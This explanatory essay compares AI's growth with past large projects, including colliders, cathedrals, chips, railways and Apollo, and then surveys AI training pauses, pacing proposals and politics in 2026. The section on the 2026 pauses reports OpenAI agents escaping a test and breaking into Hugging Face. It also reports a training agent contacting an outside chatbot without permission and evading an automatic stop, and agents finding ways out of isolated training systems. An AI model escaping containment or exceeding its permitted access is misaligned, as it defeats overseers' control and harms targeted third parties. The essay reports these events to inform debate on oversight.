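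The collider's estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to over $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled it that October, after the project had spent about $2 billion and dug over 20 km of tunnel. Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, in *Tunnel Visions* (2015), blame rising costs, poor management, the lack of foreign partners and the end of the Cold War. Europe's Large Hadron Collider, which reuses an older machine's tunnel, now reaches 6.8 TeV. A ring around the Earth's equator with the same magnets would reach about 16,000 TeV by the formula, so the Earth's size was not yet limiting colliders.

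### The cases that do not fit

Beauvais Cathedral in northern France is the best-known case in which the structure itself failed. Cathedral vaults rose from about 33 m at Notre-Dame in Paris, begun in 1163, to 42 m at Amiens and 48 m at Beauvais. The builders finished the choir at Beauvais in 1272, and part of it fell in 1284. The causes suggested in later studies are wind, uneven settling and badly placed piers.

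Even so, Beauvais had not reached the limit of its material. The engineer Jacques Heyman calculated that the stone in Gothic cathedrals typically carries less than a tenth of the pressure that would crush it. Masons added piers and rebuilt the vaults to the same height, and those vaults still stand. They also completed a 153 m tower in 1569, which fell four years later. The town never had the money to build the nave. The collapse showed that the masons' design was unsafe, but cost and war did more to keep the cathedral unfinished.

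Electron accelerators came closer to a physical limit. An electron on a curved path gives off energy as light, and the loss per lap grows with *E*⁴/*R*, where *E* is the electron's energy and *R* is the radius of the curve. In the 27 km tunnel that the Large Hadron Collider now occupies, electrons at 104 GeV (0.104 TeV) lost about 3% of their energy on every lap. At twice that energy they would have lost about a quarter. Physicists can avoid the problem with a larger ring, a straight accelerator or heavier particles, but engineering cannot eliminate the loss for electrons in that tunnel.

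The clearest exception is the speed of computer chips. Intel's first processor, in 1971, ran at 740 kHz, and its fastest in 2004 ran at 3.8 GHz, about 5,000 times faster. The fastest chips now run at about 6 GHz. Until around 2005, engineers lowered the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which kept the heat per square centimetre roughly constant. But a transistor at low voltage leaks current when it is off. At room temperature, its current can change by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts, because of the random thermal motion of electrons.

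Computing power kept growing because designers put many processors side by side. AI training, which uses thousands of chips at once, benefited greatly from this approach. A hard limit on one part of a technology may therefore have little effect on the whole, as long as another part can still improve.

The general claim holds for most of these projects, but physics often determined how quickly they became expensive, as with Concorde's drag and the collider's ring. AI capability could stop growing in the same way, if a physical law made each step more expensive and people refused to pay.

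### Moore's law and the growing effort behind it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and NVIDIA's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep this going. They split growth into two parts:

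growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of chip researchers by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, but by 2014 the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to sustain that rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen 18-fold, or by about 6.8% a year.

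Even so, the returns to chip research were good, and the industry did not appear to be close to a limit. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so Eth and Davidson's *r* was about 5 for chips. The same calculation for the productivity of the whole US economy gives only about 0.3.

Moore's law did not lead to explosive growth, even though its *r* was far above 1, because denser chips did little of the research. People had to supply the extra effort, and the number of researchers grew slowly. AI research may come to depend less on people, but its *r* is much lower, around 1.

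### Spending as a share of the economy

The table shows each project's spending in its peak year as a share of its home country's economic output that year. For AI, it uses the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026, though that may not be the peak year. Nobody has comparable accounts for the pyramids or cathedrals.

| Project and year | Spending | National output | Share |
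|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | £44 million | about £650 million | 7% |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | about $0.9 billion | $224 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3.0 billion | $813 billion | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, 1966 | $5.9 billion | $813 billion | 0.7% |
| Super Collider, 1993 | $0.5 billion | $6.9 trillion | 0.008% |
| AI (four companies), 2026 | about $730 billion | about $31 trillion | 2.4% |

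Deborah Stine also put both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4% of US output in a 2009 study for the Congressional Research Service. AI spending in 2026 is about six times that share, but only a third of the railways' share. If the four companies kept raising their spending by 77% a year, they would roughly match the railways' share in 2028. Epoch AI's narrower estimate, which covers AI data centres, hardware and networks, is 1.4% of US output in early 2026, or a fifth of the railways' share.

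These projects also differed in who paid for them. Taxpayers funded the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Super Collider, and Congress could end the Super Collider by refusing to fund it for one year. Private investors funded the railways and are funding AI. They will usually keep paying as long as they expect a profit, even if the total is a larger share of the economy than any peacetime government would spend on a Moon landing.

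They also don't show how long the purchase lasts. A railway line could carry trains for a century with repairs, so the lines of the 1840s were still useful after their first owners had lost their money. AI chips may be worth replacing after about five years. At that rate, a company has to spend about $20 a year to keep $100 of chips in service, compared with $2 a year for an asset that lasts 50 years. If AI investment stopped, the buildings and power lines would remain, but most of the chips would soon be outdated.

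National output is also an imperfect measure for comparing AI spending. The four companies build data centres in many countries and buy chips made in Taiwan, so part of their spending never enters the US economy.

### Where AI differs

AI earns revenue, unlike Apollo or the Super Collider, so it can grow without a legislature voting each year to fund it. The railways also earned revenue, but their building boom ended when profits disappointed investors. Their history suggests that AI could suffer a crash and then grow for decades afterwards, at whatever pace its customers would pay for.

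AI also has no fixed endpoint. Apollo had a deadline and a destination, so everyone could see when it had succeeded, whereas AI developers can always aim for a model that does longer or harder tasks. Moore's law and particle accelerators have no fixed endpoint either, and both slowed because each step became more expensive.

The third difference matters most. Trains carried rails for new lines, and engineers have long used computers to design chips, but neither trains nor computers could take over planning the next improvement. AI already does part of the research that improves AI. The evidence so far suggests that this loop cannot yet sustain itself, so AI progress still resembles Moore's law, which needs more people and money each year to continue. None of the eight projects shows what would happen if the loop became self-sustaining.

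### The pauses of 2026

Several earlier projects ended because someone decided to end them. The events of 2026 give some idea of whether people could do the same with AI.

In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, 1,134 AI workers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

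OpenAI then paused part of its training. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

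A month later OpenAI had to pause training again. On 20 September an agent in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and found a way to question an outside chatbot without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began a review three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to end the run. The company resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

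OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that when OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out, they found weaknesses in almost every service still connecting the training systems to the outside.

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, so shelving one model did not stop the series. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's new safety requirements slow releases.

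Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough by then. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and over 100 more employees are following. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

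These delays are short compared with the pace of AI. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a complete stop would cost the following amounts of growth:

| Delay | Length | Growth lost if everything had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 8% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 6% |
| Anthropic, from November | at least 6 weeks | 27% |

The real losses were probably smaller, because each company stopped only part of its work. A single pause also delays later gains by its own length without lowering the growth rate afterwards, so a six-week pause moves a thousandfold gain from 40 months away to a little over 41.

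The pauses show that companies can stop training when they choose to, even in a race. OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors did not immediately punish the company for the delay.

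### Rules for a slower pace

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in 2023 and later that pausing AI development made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He also wrote that older models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

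Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of AI development, and that those countries then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a halt to training "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

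The November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and proof of better safety before a model passes certain levels of capability. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that, under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

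A fixed wait between generations barely affects slow growth but greatly slows an intelligence explosion. Suppose one generation of AI takes 180 days to build the next, which then takes 90 days, then 45, and so on. Ten generations would take about 360 days. With a 60-day wait each time, they would take about 960 days, and with a 14-day wait, about 500. However fast the models became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year. Each generation could still be a very large step, so the rule would also need to limit the size of each step.

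OpenAI made its own proposal hours after Amodei's essay. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring the gap partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Perplexity equals *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss of about 1.94 that a scaling law gives for the Chinchilla model corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

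Perplexity is a poor measure for this kind of limit because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable without making it much better at predicting text. Diario TI notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity misses such gains and is hard to compare between companies. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limit, whereas Amodei wants it enforced by law.

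Outside checks are already proving difficult. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but finds that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It also argues that heavy regulation would protect large companies from new competitors. That worry is reasonable, but regulation could slow AI development even if it favoured large companies.

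### Whether governments would stop it

The US government has refused to slow AI down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that in September, two days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He also called the warnings exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds that Congress was divided and that major safety laws looked unlikely before a serious incident.

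Little had changed by early December. Trump and technology executives had agreed on voluntary safety standards on 29 September, including independent audits, but no law required companies to follow them. Many voters want more than voluntary standards. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), though the poll did not establish which rules they would support.

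The obstacle to slowing AI is a lack of political will more than a lack of ability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation, starting with a temporary ban on improving their most advanced models, including those they use internally. Congress ended the Super Collider and the American supersonic airliner by cutting off its own funding, but to end the growth of AI it would have to forbid companies from spending their own money.

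A slowdown in one country would also leave its rivals free to continue. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of an agreement on the pace of development.

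The United States and the Soviet Union stopped building ever-larger nuclear bombs in the middle of the Cold War, while they were still rivals. Bigger bombs had little military use, and each side could detect the other's large tests from thousands of kilometres away. AI differs in both respects, since more capable AI is useful to almost everyone who has it, and nobody can yet tell from a distance what a data centre is training.
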